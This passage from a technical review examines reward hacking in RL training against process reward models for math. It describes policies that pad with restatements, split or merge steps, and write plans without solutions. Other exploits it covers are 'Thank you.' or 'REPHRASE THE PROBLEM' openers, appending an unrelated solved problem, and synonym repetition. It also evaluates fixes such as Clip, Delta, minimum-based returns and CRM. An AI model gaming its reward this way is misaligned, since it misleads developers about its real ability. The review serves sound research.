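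The Qwen grader therefore looks robust to verbosity in one study but highly sensitive to padding in the other. Several differences between the studies' designs could explain this.

In an example from Tiwari and colleagues, the step "Divide both sides by 4 to isolate x" becomes a longer account of the same division, but it is still one step with one score. EST-PRM's restatements are new steps with their own scores. EST-PRM also adds confident phrases to existing steps, so the effects of longer steps and extra steps can be roughly compared within one study. The phrases inflated 13.9% of the Qwen grader's scores, and restatements inflated 47.6%. For DeepSeek, the figures were 8.1% and 38.8%. For Skywork, the two rates were close. The Qwen and DeepSeek results suggest that much of the gain comes from adding steps rather than just words, though a phrase like "Clearly" is also much shorter than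 a restatement.

The aggregation rules also differed. EST-PRM averaged the step scores for all five graders, while Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score for the Qwen grader and the last for Skywork. Under either of their rules, a restatement in the middle of a solution does not raise the score if the original steps keep their scores. Their rules also fit the graders better than the mean does. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Qwen grader, consider a minimum generally acceptable for scores of step correctness, and the last score suits Skywork because it is a value grader. EST-PRM's figures therefore describe each grader combined with the mean, and a developer who used the Qwen grader with a minimum should expect far fewer inflated scores than 47.6%.

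Part of the disagreement may also come from the units. If a score rises from 0.30 to 0.34, EST-PRM counts it as inflated by 13%, while *Reward Under Attack* records a change of 0.04 and treats the grader as stable. Math-Shepherd's average change under padding, −0.027, would look unremarkable on the scale *Reward Under Attack* uses.

Neither team ran a direct comparison, which would put the same restatement inside an existing step in one version and in its own step in another, then score both versions under each rule.

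### Moving the boundaries of a fixed solution

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing step boundaries alone, with every word left in place. They trained a grader for long solutions in which the model corrects itself. For each problem in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), they generated 32 solutions with a small reasoning model and kept ten, of which at most two were correct. They divided these solutions either at blank lines or at words that signal reflection, joining short segments together in the second case. Four graders then picked the best of the ten.

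| Grader | Right picks, cut at reflection words | Right picks, cut at blank lines |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Math-Shepherd | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Skywork | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Grader by Yang and colleagues | 53.3% | 50.0% |

The exam has 30 problems, so no grader's result changed by more than one problem. This is mildly reassuring for developers who rank solutions, but it is weak evidence about training. Yang and colleagues used the score of the last step, which depends less on the number of steps than a sum, mean or product does. They also recorded only how many picks were right. The scores could have changed a good deal without changing that number, and a policy in training responds to the scores. Neither way of cutting solutions into steps was meant to raise the scores.

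Other evidence suggests that awkward cuts can affect scores. Zheng and colleagues observe that graders sometimes penalise valid reasoning because a cut falls mid-thought. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), a PRM chose between continuations while a model was writing its solution. Accuracy was 79.9% when the PRM chose at blank lines, 77.2% when it chose every 128 tokens and 73.0% when it chose every 64 tokens. But the timing of these choices also changed what the model wrote next, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of boundaries on scores.

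Splitting and merging steps are the purest examples of a policy gaining from where it puts step boundaries, but there is much less offline evidence for them than for padding.

### What a trained policy found

Tiwari and colleagues also checked whether stability in their rewording tests carried over to training. They trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems, using a grader's score as the only reward. One run used the last step's score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork grader, and the other used the lowest step score from the Qwen grader.

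With the Skywork grader, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The abstract reports rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4% for the two runs. Low accuracy alone would not be surprising, since these problems are very hard for such a small model, but it is striking that the rewards rose so far while accuracy stayed low.

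The policy trained on the Qwen grader ended up giving the same answer to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical error. The grader approved it, much like the "Thank you." in the runs by Cheng and colleagues. The aggregation rule then made it safest to stop there. When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, one harmless step can earn as much as a complete and correct proof, and every further step risks lowering the score. If the step scores were summed instead, the same sentence would earn at most 1, less than a longer solution with several high-scoring steps.

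The policy trained with the Skywork grader wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To measure how much of the reward came from style, the team reworded its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME without changing their mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The policy had scored 0.246 before training, so rewording removed 0.169 of its 0.395 gain, or 43%. Accuracy was so low that better reasoning can hardly explain the other 57%.

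The same kind of rewording had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average under the larger Skywork grader. The graders' difference in size may explain some of the gap, but the policy's training probably explains much of it. Training had moved the policy towards wording that the grader scored highly, so its solutions had more to lose from being reworded. In a separate test, the researchers searched for strings of tokens that raise a grader's score when added to flawed solutions. The search worked very well against the smallest grader but had little or no success against the two larger ones.

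Researchers chose all of the offline alterations in advance. EST-PRM drew its restatements from a short list of templates and inserted them regardless of how they affected the score. A policy in training would repeat the ones that raised its reward and drop the rest. Math-Shepherd's average loss of 0.027 is therefore a poor guide to how much padding could raise rewards in training, because the policy can learn from the 22.4% of cases in which the score rose by more than 10%. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack might expose further weaknesses. Offline tests can also overestimate the effect of padding, since a policy may never write the restatements that a researcher inserts.

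## Experiments that train one model under several reward formulas

The tests in the previous section show how graders react to changes that researchers chose. Researchers have to train a policy to find out which changes it will learn, and they need several training runs that differ in little but the scoring rule to trace those changes to the rule. Two teams have come close to that design. Cheng and colleagues compared rewarding the sum of step scores with rewarding the minimum step score, using the same grader and base models. In December 2025, Rahman and colleagues compared four formulas for turning one grader's verdicts into a reward. The number of steps rose under two of the formulas and fell to a single step under a third.

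### Four rewards from one grader

Rahman and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, to enclose each step in tags before training it against a generative grader. The grader reads the whole solution, writes an explanation of why each step is correct or incorrect, and ends with a Yes or No on the solution as a whole. It is not given the right answer. The model being trained wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and GRPO computed the advantages.

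| Formula | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Pays 1 if the final verdict is Yes and the format is valid, otherwise 0 | 41.1% |
| Step share | Pays 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × share of steps marked correct | Lowest of the four |
| Selective Advantage | Takes the verdict-only advantage, but sets it to 0 for incorrect steps in successful solutions and for correct steps in failed ones | 44.0% |
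| Global Step-Reward | Adds 0.8 × the verdict-only advantage to 0.2 × an advantage based on step rewards of +1/K or −1/K, where K is the number of steps | 41.2% |

The accuracies are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. A policy trained with a verifiable reward reached 38%, and training with random rewards left accuracy at its starting level of about 30%.

The gaps between the formulas are small compared with the uncertainty in measuring them. Elsewhere in the paper, Rahman and colleagues report an average of 45.1% on the same three tests for a policy trained on the verdict alone. That is four points above the figure in the table, presumably because they measured it at another point in training or sampled its answers differently. This difference is larger than Selective Advantage's lead of 2.9 points. The formulas had much clearer effects on the number of steps.

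### Why the number of steps grew

When the share of correct steps made up 40% of the reward, the number of steps rose along with the training reward. Rahman and colleagues show two solutions to a problem that asks for the sum of all bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. At training step 80, the model's solution had 19 steps, and at training step 270 it had 39. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70.

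Much of the growth came from splitting single steps into several. The early solution converts 17 from base b in one step, as 1·b + 7 = b + 7. The later one introduces the number in one step, writes 1·b + 7 in the next and simplifies it in a third. This splitting, along with some opening remarks, increased the number of steps for converting the two numbers from three to ten.

The later solution also contains padding, such as a step that only suggests polynomial division or modular arithmetic might help. It uses different algebra too, and it wrongly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, then takes two steps to discard it, a mistake the shorter solution avoids. The pair therefore illustrates step inflation well but doesn't isolate the effect of the step boundaries.

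The extra steps in this example probably didn't raise the reward. If the grader approves every step, the share of correct steps is 1 whether there are 19 or 39. Shorter steps raise the reward when the grader rejects one. With one step rejected, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share from 0.947 to 0.974, which adds 0.011 to the reward. Even this small difference can determine the advantages when all 16 solutions to a hard problem get the verdict No. The policy could have learned to write short steps on hard problems and then done the same on easy ones.

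The step count grew even more under Selective Advantage, although the reward does not include it. Rahman and colleagues designed this method so that training would not punish correct steps in failed solutions or reward incorrect steps in successful ones. In a run without step penalties, the step count kept rising. They explain that the grader had trouble with long solutions and marked few steps as incorrect, so most steps kept their advantage and the filter had little effect.

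This explanation fits only the successful solutions. In a failed solution, the formula gives 0 to every step marked correct, so marking nearly all the steps correct removes nearly all of the penalty.

The formula also favours short, safe steps from the beginning of training. Suppose half of the solutions in a group succeed, so that the advantages are +1 and −1. Text in steps the grader approves then receives +1 if the solution succeeds and 0 if it fails, while text in rejected steps receives 0 or −1. Training therefore encourages whatever the grader tends to approve, even if it contributes nothing to the answer, and short, obvious statements are probably the easiest to approve.

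Cutting a step just before its error helps as well, as it does when a reward counts the tokens before the first error.

### Why dividing by the number of steps led to a single step

Global Step-Reward comes from *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a method that alternates between training a policy and training a generative grader. A solution with K steps receives +1/K for each step the grader labels correct and −1/K for each it labels incorrect. Dividing by K is meant to leave the policy free to choose a number of steps that suits the problem.

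When Rahman and colleagues used this reward without step penalties, the policy eventually put its whole solution inside one pair of tags. They explain that a single correct step earns 1/1, while a longer solution earns diluted rewards. Dilution is only part of the reason, since ten rewards of 0.1 still add up to 1.

The rest of the reason is the normalisation. The method normalises and sums step rewards as the step-score version of GRPO does, subtracting the group average from every reward and then scaling the result. Suppose a group contains two solutions, both fully correct, one with a single step and one with ten:

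| | One-step solution | Ten-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 1 | 0.1 |
| Reward per step minus the average (0.18) | +0.82 | −0.08 |
| Advantage at the first token, before scaling | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| Advantage at the last token, before scaling | +0.82 | −0.08 |
| Advantage at the first token, after scaling | +3.16 | −3.16 |

The eleven step rewards add up to 2, so their average is 0.18. The formula subtracts this average once from the one-step solution and ten times from the ten-step solution. As a result, every token of the ten-step solution has a negative advantage, although the grader marked no errors in it.

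The policy does not need to stumble on a one-step solution to learn this. If all solutions in a group are fully correct, the unscaled advantage at the first token is:

advantage = 1 − (steps in this solution / average number of steps in the group)

In a group that averages ten steps, a nine-step solution gets +0.1 and an eleven-step solution gets −0.1. Each small reduction is rewarded, so training can gradually shorten the policy's solutions to one step.

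The incentive reverses when the average step reward is negative, which can happen if the grader rejects most of what the policy writes. But even wrong solutions often have a positive total reward. In an example from *RL Tango*, the grader approves the first 10 steps of a wrong 17-step solution and rejects the other 7. The step rewards add up to 3/17, or +0.18.

The collapse depended on this grader as well as on the formula. A single verdict of "incorrect" on a wrong solution written as one step would turn that +0.18 into −1, but in the runs by Rahman and colleagues, the grader removed most of this risk. It still divided the single tag's contents into its own steps and typically marked the first one correct, which kept the policy's advantages positive. In the sample that Liu and colleagues examined, most wrong solutions began with a correct step, so a favourable first verdict is weak evidence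 that the rest is correct.

*RL Tango* reports no step counts, so it is unclear whether its own policies drifted in the same direction. Its settings make the drift less likely:

- The weight on the step rewards starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, specifically to reduce reward hacking late in training. Rahman and colleagues kept the weight at 0.2. In the two-solution example, the step rewards contribute ±0.63 to the combined advantage at a weight of 0.2, ±0.32 at 0.1 and only ±0.003 at 0.001.
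- The rest of the reward comes from known answers instead of the grader's verdict.
- The grader continues to learn during training, and its instructions require exactly one verdict for each tagged step.

With these settings, the policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks after 200 training steps, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with known answers alone. On a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words, the policy's accuracy stayed flat for the first 20 training steps when the grader was kept fixed. *RL Tango* attributes this to inaccurate step rewards. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from updating the grader, and a developer who borrows only the reward formula would not get that benefit.

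Rahman and colleagues do not define the step penalties that these runs lacked or say which of the reported accuracies come from runs with penalties. The same penalty cannot have worked for both formulas. Penalizing each step would restrain the growth under Selective Advantage but speed up the collapse under Global Step-Reward, where the penalty has to fall on solutions with too few steps. This omission is important because Selective Advantage has the best accuracy of the four, and that accuracy may be partly due to a penalty that the paper does not define.

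### Why summed scores led to plans without solutions

Cheng and colleagues used a more conventional grader, which gives each step a numerical score, a negative one if the step looks wrong. They trained it on PRM800K's human labels and split solutions into steps at blank lines. The policy generated eight responses to each problem.

When each reasoning step's return was the sum of its own score and all later ones, training collapsed by its 25th step. By the 80th, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The model had learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. In one example, the problem is to find the value of a sum of three trigonometric terms. The response lists seven steps, with advice such as converting cotangents to tangents, and ends by recommending that the reader add up the results, but it never calculates a number.

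A sample from the training run shows how this happened. The first three of its nine steps are planning, and the other six are the attempted solution. The last column shows the alternative that Cheng and colleagues propose, calculated here from their formula and the temperature (T) in their main experiments.

| Step | Score | Return under the sum | Minimum-based return (T = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
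| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

Under the sum, the planning steps have positive returns because their high scores outweigh the errors that follow. Every step of the actual solution has a negative return, including step 4, which the grader scored at 0.90. If we ignore the baseline, an update on this sample makes planning more likely and solving less likely.

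The minimum-based return treats the worst step as the measure of the whole solution. Each step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, because it led there or is the worst step itself. Later steps receive 0. To get this result with little change to existing training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight and then add up the weighted scores as usual:

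weight of a step = exp(−its score / T) / sum of exp(−score / T) over all steps

A lower temperature T concentrates more of the weight on the lowest score. In the example, step 7 has 82% of the weight at T = 0.1, so the returns are close to the exact values of −0.70 for steps 1 to 7 and 0 for steps 8 and 9. An extra high-scoring step would get almost no weight, which removes most of the incentive for padding.

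The minimum still leaves an incentive to plan without solving. Stopping after step 3 would have raised the response's sum only from 2.54 to 2.71, but its minimum from −0.70 to 0.75. Comparing finished responses would therefore suggest that the minimum is the more dangerous rule.

The minimum probably has the better record because of how the policy changes during training. The sum pushes the policy towards planning whenever it writes an ordinary faulty solution like this one, whereas the minimum makes the planning steps less likely along with the rest of the solution. With the minimum, training can reinforce the shortcut only after the policy happens to write a response that stops early.

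The minimum-based runs stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, but accuracy varied with the temperature, T. Cheng and colleagues tried three values on Qwen2.5-7B, with one run each. Average accuracy was 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at both T = 0.01, which is closer to a true minimum, and T = 1, which is further away. These results support using a softened minimum but don't show that the exact minimum would do as well.

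### Collapse to one step and to none

Cheng and colleagues also saw solutions collapse to a single step when the baseline subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions once for every step. The policy stopped writing blank lines.

In the published example, a triangle has sides of 34, 34 and 32, and the problem asks for the median to the side of 32. The correct length is 30. The response works through coordinates in many short lines, misplaces two corners and arrives at √545, or about 23.3. Because the response contains no blank line, the grader scored all of it as one step. The reasoning still proceeds in small inferences, so the policy changed its step boundaries much more than its reasoning.

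To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues switched to a baseline that is the same at every token, however many steps the response has. They also computed it from the maximum response length of 8,192 tokens instead of the actual length, to avoid favouring longer or shorter responses.

The collapse in the study by Rahman and colleagues has essentially the same cause. In both studies, a solution's step rewards add up to about the same total however many steps it has, because the formula either divides by the number of steps or approximates the lowest score. Both formulas then subtract an average once per step, which favours fewer steps whenever the average is positive. One team marked steps with blank lines and used a numerical grader, while the other marked them with tags and used a generative grader. Both policies moved toward fewer steps, as expected from the arithmetic, and ended up writing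 only one. This is the best evidence so far that a policy can learn to exploit its control over step boundaries.

Correcting the baseline did not stop reward hacking. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on step scores, their policies eventually began producing irrelevant or empty replies. The grader scored these replies highly because it could not detect that no solution would follow.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the minimum-based formula delayed reward hacking from training step 25 to step 270. The process reward then rose while the share of right answers, which Cheng and colleagues recorded but did not use for training, fell sharply. The 49.3% average accuracy they report for this method comes from the best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the later drop.

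They suggest generative graders as a possible solution because they can take the whole response into account. Rahman and colleagues' grader is generative, but it had a different weakness. When they rewarded the final verdict without checking the format, the policy learned to add an unrelated problem, with a correct solution, after its attempt at the real one. In one case it answered 2.5 to a problem whose answer is 204, then multiplied a matrix by −1/2 and received the full reward. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell to nearly zero.

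This exploit did not depend on step boundaries. A grader that gave only an overall verdict also failed, though only after about 400 training steps. The format check, which forbids text after the final answer, stopped the exploit.

### Known answers for a tenth of the problems

Cheng and colleagues found that policies trained with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as a policy trained on verifiable rewards to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. To keep this advantage while limiting reward hacking, they added a verifiable reward for about 800 of their 8,000 problems.

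With the minimum-based return, this run was about as stable as training on verifiable rewards alone. Its learning rate was twice as high as in the run that used only step scores, which makes its stability more impressive. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average accuracy of 53.3%, compared with 49.3% for step scores alone and 48.3% for verifiable rewards alone. The average hides large differences between the benchmarks:

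| Benchmark | Step scores only | With known answers for a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Minerva Math | 38.2% | 37.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.7% | 44.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Reported average | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from AMC 2023, a set of only 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the two policies are 0.6 points apart on average. One of the published figures seems wrong, because the five scores in the first column average 48.3%. The other two base models improved by 2 and 3 points, and their gains were spread more evenly. Known answers therefore probably helped accuracy, but their clearer benefit was preventing the collapse at step 270.

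Training on summed scores still collapsed at step 25 when the same share of problems had known answers. The minimum-based version also failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run on Qwen2.5-7B. Up to step 360, the wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than the right ones, without visible harm. Then some long, repetitive responses ended in correct answers and earned the verifiable reward, and within five updates rewards and accuracy dropped sharply.

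The team tried giving no reward to correct responses that repeated themselves, but this hardly helped. Their program detected only word-for-word repetition, and the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. The step grader's training data contained no such repetition. The answer check covers only the final answer, so it rejects empty replies but accepts a correct solution with any amount of repetition around it.

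### How far the comparisons isolate the formula

Rahman and colleagues plot the number of steps for the three formulas that use step verdicts, but not for the verdict-only run. Plotting that run would have shown how much the number changes when the formula does not directly reward splitting or merging. Some of the growth under the other formulas could be a general effect of training, but that cannot explain why the same policy and grader produced more steps under two formulas and a single step under another.

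Both teams penalised the policy for drifting from the original model, using the same small but not unusual weight of 0.001, yet the growth and the collapse still occurred. The choice of training algorithm may matter less than the reward formula. Cheng and colleagues tried four ways of computing advantages with the minimum-based return and known answers. The runs performed similarly for the first 150 steps, although one later became temporarily unstable.

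The evidence is weaker on how much of the gain came from boundaries rather than wording. The two collapses to one step fairly clearly came from boundaries, because the formulas directly favour a lower step count. The cause of step inflation is less clear, because the policy rewrote its solutions as it divided them. Rahman and colleagues could have checked by regrading the 39-step solution with its tags moved to give 19 steps and its wording unchanged, but they report no such test. The planning responses and the empty replies are changes of content, which a different division into steps would not have corrected.

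All of these policies were small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and both teams trained them only on mathematics. Neither team reports repeating its runs with different random seeds, so the timing of the failures, such as training step 25 or 270, could easily differ in another run. The direction of the changes is more reliable, particularly for the collapse to one step, which two teams observed independently.

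## Reports of padding and repetition from other training runs

Most reports of padding come from researchers who noticed it while pursuing another goal, such as higher accuracy. A survey by Liu and colleagues cites three studies in which policies trained on mathematics added many correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote extremely few, without becoming more accurate.

These reports show that padding happens in ordinary training runs, but they don't reliably show how often. Authors can only describe the failures they notice, and a team may never have looked for padding if its policy padded without losing accuracy. Papers that report padding usually also propose a remedy, which gives their authors a reason to show a run failing without it. Few report rates of padding or results from repeated runs.

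### One-word steps

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, October 2024) examined whether a step grader helps training when a program can already check the final answer. The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, as the policy. They trained a grader of the same size on hard labels like Math-Shepherd's, based on eight continuations of each step. The policy's reward was the sum of its step scores, plus 5 for a right answer, so six steps scoring 0.9 each added more reward (5.4) than a right answer did.

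During training, the policy's solutions grew much longer, with many more steps. One problem asks for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The policy's first steps were "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 even though it hadn't stated a pattern or a formula. Later steps were just an emoji or a single word. The whole response scored 146.42. Since no step can score above 1 and a right answer adds only 5, the response must have had more than 140 steps.

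The grader gave the single words low scores, such as 0.12 for "Step ready" and 0.13 for "Step nothing". But the reward was the sum of the scores, so the policy could still increase it by adding any step that scored above zero. A better grader might have given "Understand pattern" less than 0.98, but it would have had to score useless steps at exactly 0 to remove the incentive to add them.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
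|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and summed step scores | 11.2% after one pass through the data |
| Right answers and normalised step scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
| Right answers and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers and step scores with both | 31.4% |

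Adding the step scores cut the policy's accuracy to less than half its original level, even though correct answers still earned a reward. Normalising the scores, as the step-score version of GRPO does, only delayed the decline. Gao and colleagues penalised drift from the original model with a weight of 0.1, a hundred times the weight used by Cheng and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the algorithms and rewards differ, but a fairly strong penalty evidently did not prevent padding.

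### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step rewards. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets anything above zero to zero:

Clip reward = min(score − threshold, 0)

With Clip, a step can lower the total reward but never raise it. In the six-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, only the faulty fourth step falls below a hypothetical threshold of 0.8, so the total is −0.6. Adding four restatements that score 0.95 each doesn't change the total, while adding a one-word step that scores 0.13 lowers it by another 0.67. Clip therefore removes the reward for padding but not the incentive to merge steps. If the policy combines steps 3 to 5 and the grader gives the merged step 0.6, the total rises to −0.2.

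The second change, Delta, rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next one:

Delta reward = score of this step − score of the next step

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets 0 because the answer check already covers it. When the algorithm adds up the rewards from any step onwards, the later scores cancel, so each step before the last receives its own score plus the reward for the answer. The policy can no longer increase the reward for its opening lines by adding more steps after them.

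However, an added step still receives its own score. Delta discourages one-word steps by giving them 0.13, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary step, but a restatement receives 0.95, slightly more than an ordinary step. Applying Clip first removes this advantage because the restatement and the ordinary step both score 0. This may be why the combination worked best, although the three versions differ by only about a point.

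The team also tested the formulas on altered copies of a finished solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards. They appended steps such as "Step done", repeated a middle step, or repeated the final sentence. The first two kinds of copy scored much higher than the original when the formula summed the scores, and also when it applied a penalty for each step. When the formula divided the scores by the number of steps, a copy that repeated the final sentence enough times also beat the original. Clip and Delta bounded the rewards for added and repeated steps.

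In full training runs, Clip and Delta mostly stopped the step grader from doing harm. Gao and colleagues compared step scores with both changes against rewarding right answers alone, using six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When the models always chose their most likely next token, accuracy on MATH changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 points, with an average gain of 0.4. When the models sampled answers at random, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points and averaged 1.2. The team doesn't report repeated training runs, so some of these gains could be due to chance.

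### "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM"

In the same month, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reported a much smaller piece of padding in *Rewarding Progress*. They trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics, treating each line as a step. They graded each step by estimating how often a separate model, called the prover, would reach the right answer if it continued from there. In some runs, they combined this chance of success with the usual reward for right answers.

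The policy then learned to begin its answer to every question with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In one published example, the task is to evaluate x² + y² − z² + 2xy for x = −3, y = 5 and z = −4. The policy's output restates the task in capital letters, includes a plan to plug in the values and simplify, and gives the answer −2 without showing a calculation. The correct value is −12. In another example, the policy gives the correct expression for the sum of five consecutive integers. Setlur and colleagues saw similar behaviour in several training runs but don't say how many.

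The line earned a reward because the prover could usually solve the problem anyway. Suppose the prover succeeds 70% of the time when it sees only the question. The table compares rewarding the prover's chance of success after a step with rewarding the change in that chance, which Setlur and colleagues call progress. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| First step | Prover's chance afterwards | Reward for the chance | Reward for the change |
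|---|---|---|---|
| "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| A useful substitution | 0.85 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| A wrong equation | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 |

When the reward is the prover's chance of success, a line that accomplishes nothing still gets 0.70, because the prover had that chance before the policy wrote anything. Rewarding only the change in that chance subtracts the starting 0.70, so the line gets zero.

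The useful substitution has the highest reward in both columns, yet the policy didn't switch to it. The two rewards would have the same effect if each update compared every possible first step, because the subtraction lowers all the alternatives equally. But real training samples only a few responses. If a sampled step has a positive reward and nothing is subtracted, the update makes that step more likely, even when a better one exists. An easy line that the policy already writes occasionally can become dominant before the policy has sampled enough good alternatives. Setlur and colleagues found that their policy did not recover from this, although correct answers would have earned more.

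Delta has a similar weakness in theory. Once the later scores cancel, it gives each step its own score plus the reward for the answer, the same form of reward that led to "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Delta differs crucially from the progress reward in that it subtracts the next step's score rather than the previous step's. The runs by Gao and colleagues may have avoided this problem because their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict future rewards and subtracts its prediction. They also gave a right answer five times the weight of a step score.

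The progress reward needs a suitable prover. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any starting point and a very weak one fails from almost any, so in both cases hardly any step changes its chances. If the prover is the policy itself, the progress reward adds nothing to the reward for right answers. With a 2-billion-parameter prover, policies trained with the progress reward were over 7% more accurate than policies trained on outcome rewards alone, and they reached the same accuracy about six times faster. Setlur and colleagues do not count useless steps in these runs, so the results do not show whether padding disappeared.

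Their reward also doesn't punish a useless step, because they believe a model may need trivial or repetitive steps on its way to an answer. Later methods can penalise such steps. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards the change in accuracy between neighbouring steps, because rewards based on accuracy alone are never negative and so cannot penalise ineffective steps. But a solution often needs several steps before its chances improve, so the method looks a few steps ahead and gives the earlier ones a discounted share of the next large change. A restatement could therefore receive some of the credit for a decisive step that follows it. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead measures how much each step raises the model's probability of the known answer, and uses the result to decide which steps should bear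 the penalty for a long solution.

### Repetition under two other graders

Zhang, Shan and colleagues reported a more extreme form of repetition in *Linking Process to Outcome* (September 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without known answers, split its responses into steps at blank lines and compared several graders. These included an ordinary PRM, which classified steps as correct or incorrect, and PQM, which learned to rank the steps within a solution.

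Under both graders, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The team measured repetition as the share of two-word and three-word sequences that had already appeared in a response, and this share came close to its maximum. In one example, the problem gives the sum of two terms of an arithmetic sequence and asks for the sum of the first nine. The policy correctly derived the middle term, 9, and needed only to multiply it by 9. It got the last line wrong, started the solution again and then wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms:" over and over. In a second example, a counting problem about a town's residents, it kept writing requests for the maximum and minimum of an unrelated function.

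The result is consistent with how these runs computed reward. They added up the rewards of all later steps, and a sum of positive scores grows with each added step. However, the published curves show length and repetition but not the number of steps, so it is unclear how many of the repeated lines the grader scored separately.

The remedy, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), ties the step scores to the final answer. For each step, its grader estimates h, the chance that the solution goes irreparably wrong at this step, given that it was still sound before. The chance that the whole solution is right is then the product of (1 − h) over all steps. Each step receives the logarithm of its own factor:

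CRM reward = log(1 − h)

The rewards for a solution's steps add up to the logarithm of its estimated chance of being right. To make this estimate realistic, training the grader raises it for solutions with right answers and lowers it for solutions with wrong ones. The training also teaches the grader to find the step where a wrong solution first fails.

Repetition can't raise the total under CRM, because no step has a reward above zero. Suppose the grader estimates a 1% chance that a restatement ruins the solution. An ordinary grader might score the restatement at 0.99, so 200 copies would add 198 to a sum. Under CRM, each copy gets a reward of about −0.01, so 200 copies lower the total by about 2, the same drop as if the solution's chance of being right had fallen to 13% of what it was.

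CRM's training run remained stable, and its policy was clearly more accurate than those trained with the other two graders:

| Training reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6% | 10.0% | 36.9% |
| PQM | 72.0% | 13.3% | 36.6% |
| CRM | 77.8% | 43.3% | 48.5% |
| Known answers | 76.2% | 30.0% | 43.7% |
| CRM and known answers | 80.4% | 33.3% | 49.7% |

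The scores for the ordinary PRM and PQM probably come from before the worst of the collapse, since both methods' accuracy on MATH-500 fell sharply early in training. The AIME results are noisy. The exam has 30 problems, and adding known answers to CRM reduced the number solved from 13 to 10.

The logarithm is not enough on its own. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the scores of the ordinary PRM and PQM, the responses became very short and accuracy was again low. A policy can raise any sum of log scores by writing fewer steps. The same thing happened when they kept CRM's grader but used 1 − h as the reward, without the logarithm. This result is harder to explain, because that reward is positive and should favour more steps. The published results do not show what the short responses contained. The policies trained with 1 − h and with the logarithm of PRM scores also had identical accuracy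 on four of the six benchmarks, which is odd for separate training runs and a reason for some caution about these comparisons.

CRM may also be open to the "Thank you." exploit from Cheng and colleagues' runs, although the policy trained with it didn't learn the exploit. A harmless opening sentence has almost no chance of ruining a solution, so a policy that stopped there might receive close to the highest possible reward.

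### True sentences that add nothing

The most recent of these accounts, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, February 2026), concerns reading instead of mathematics. The team trained reasoning models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters to answer questions from a supplied passage. Small models often make claims in their reasoning that the passage does not support. To discourage this, FaithRL, their method, splits the reasoning into sentences and has a grader compare each one with the passage. If the final answer is right, a supported sentence earns +1 and an unsupported one −1. If the answer is wrong, all of the reasoning earns −1.

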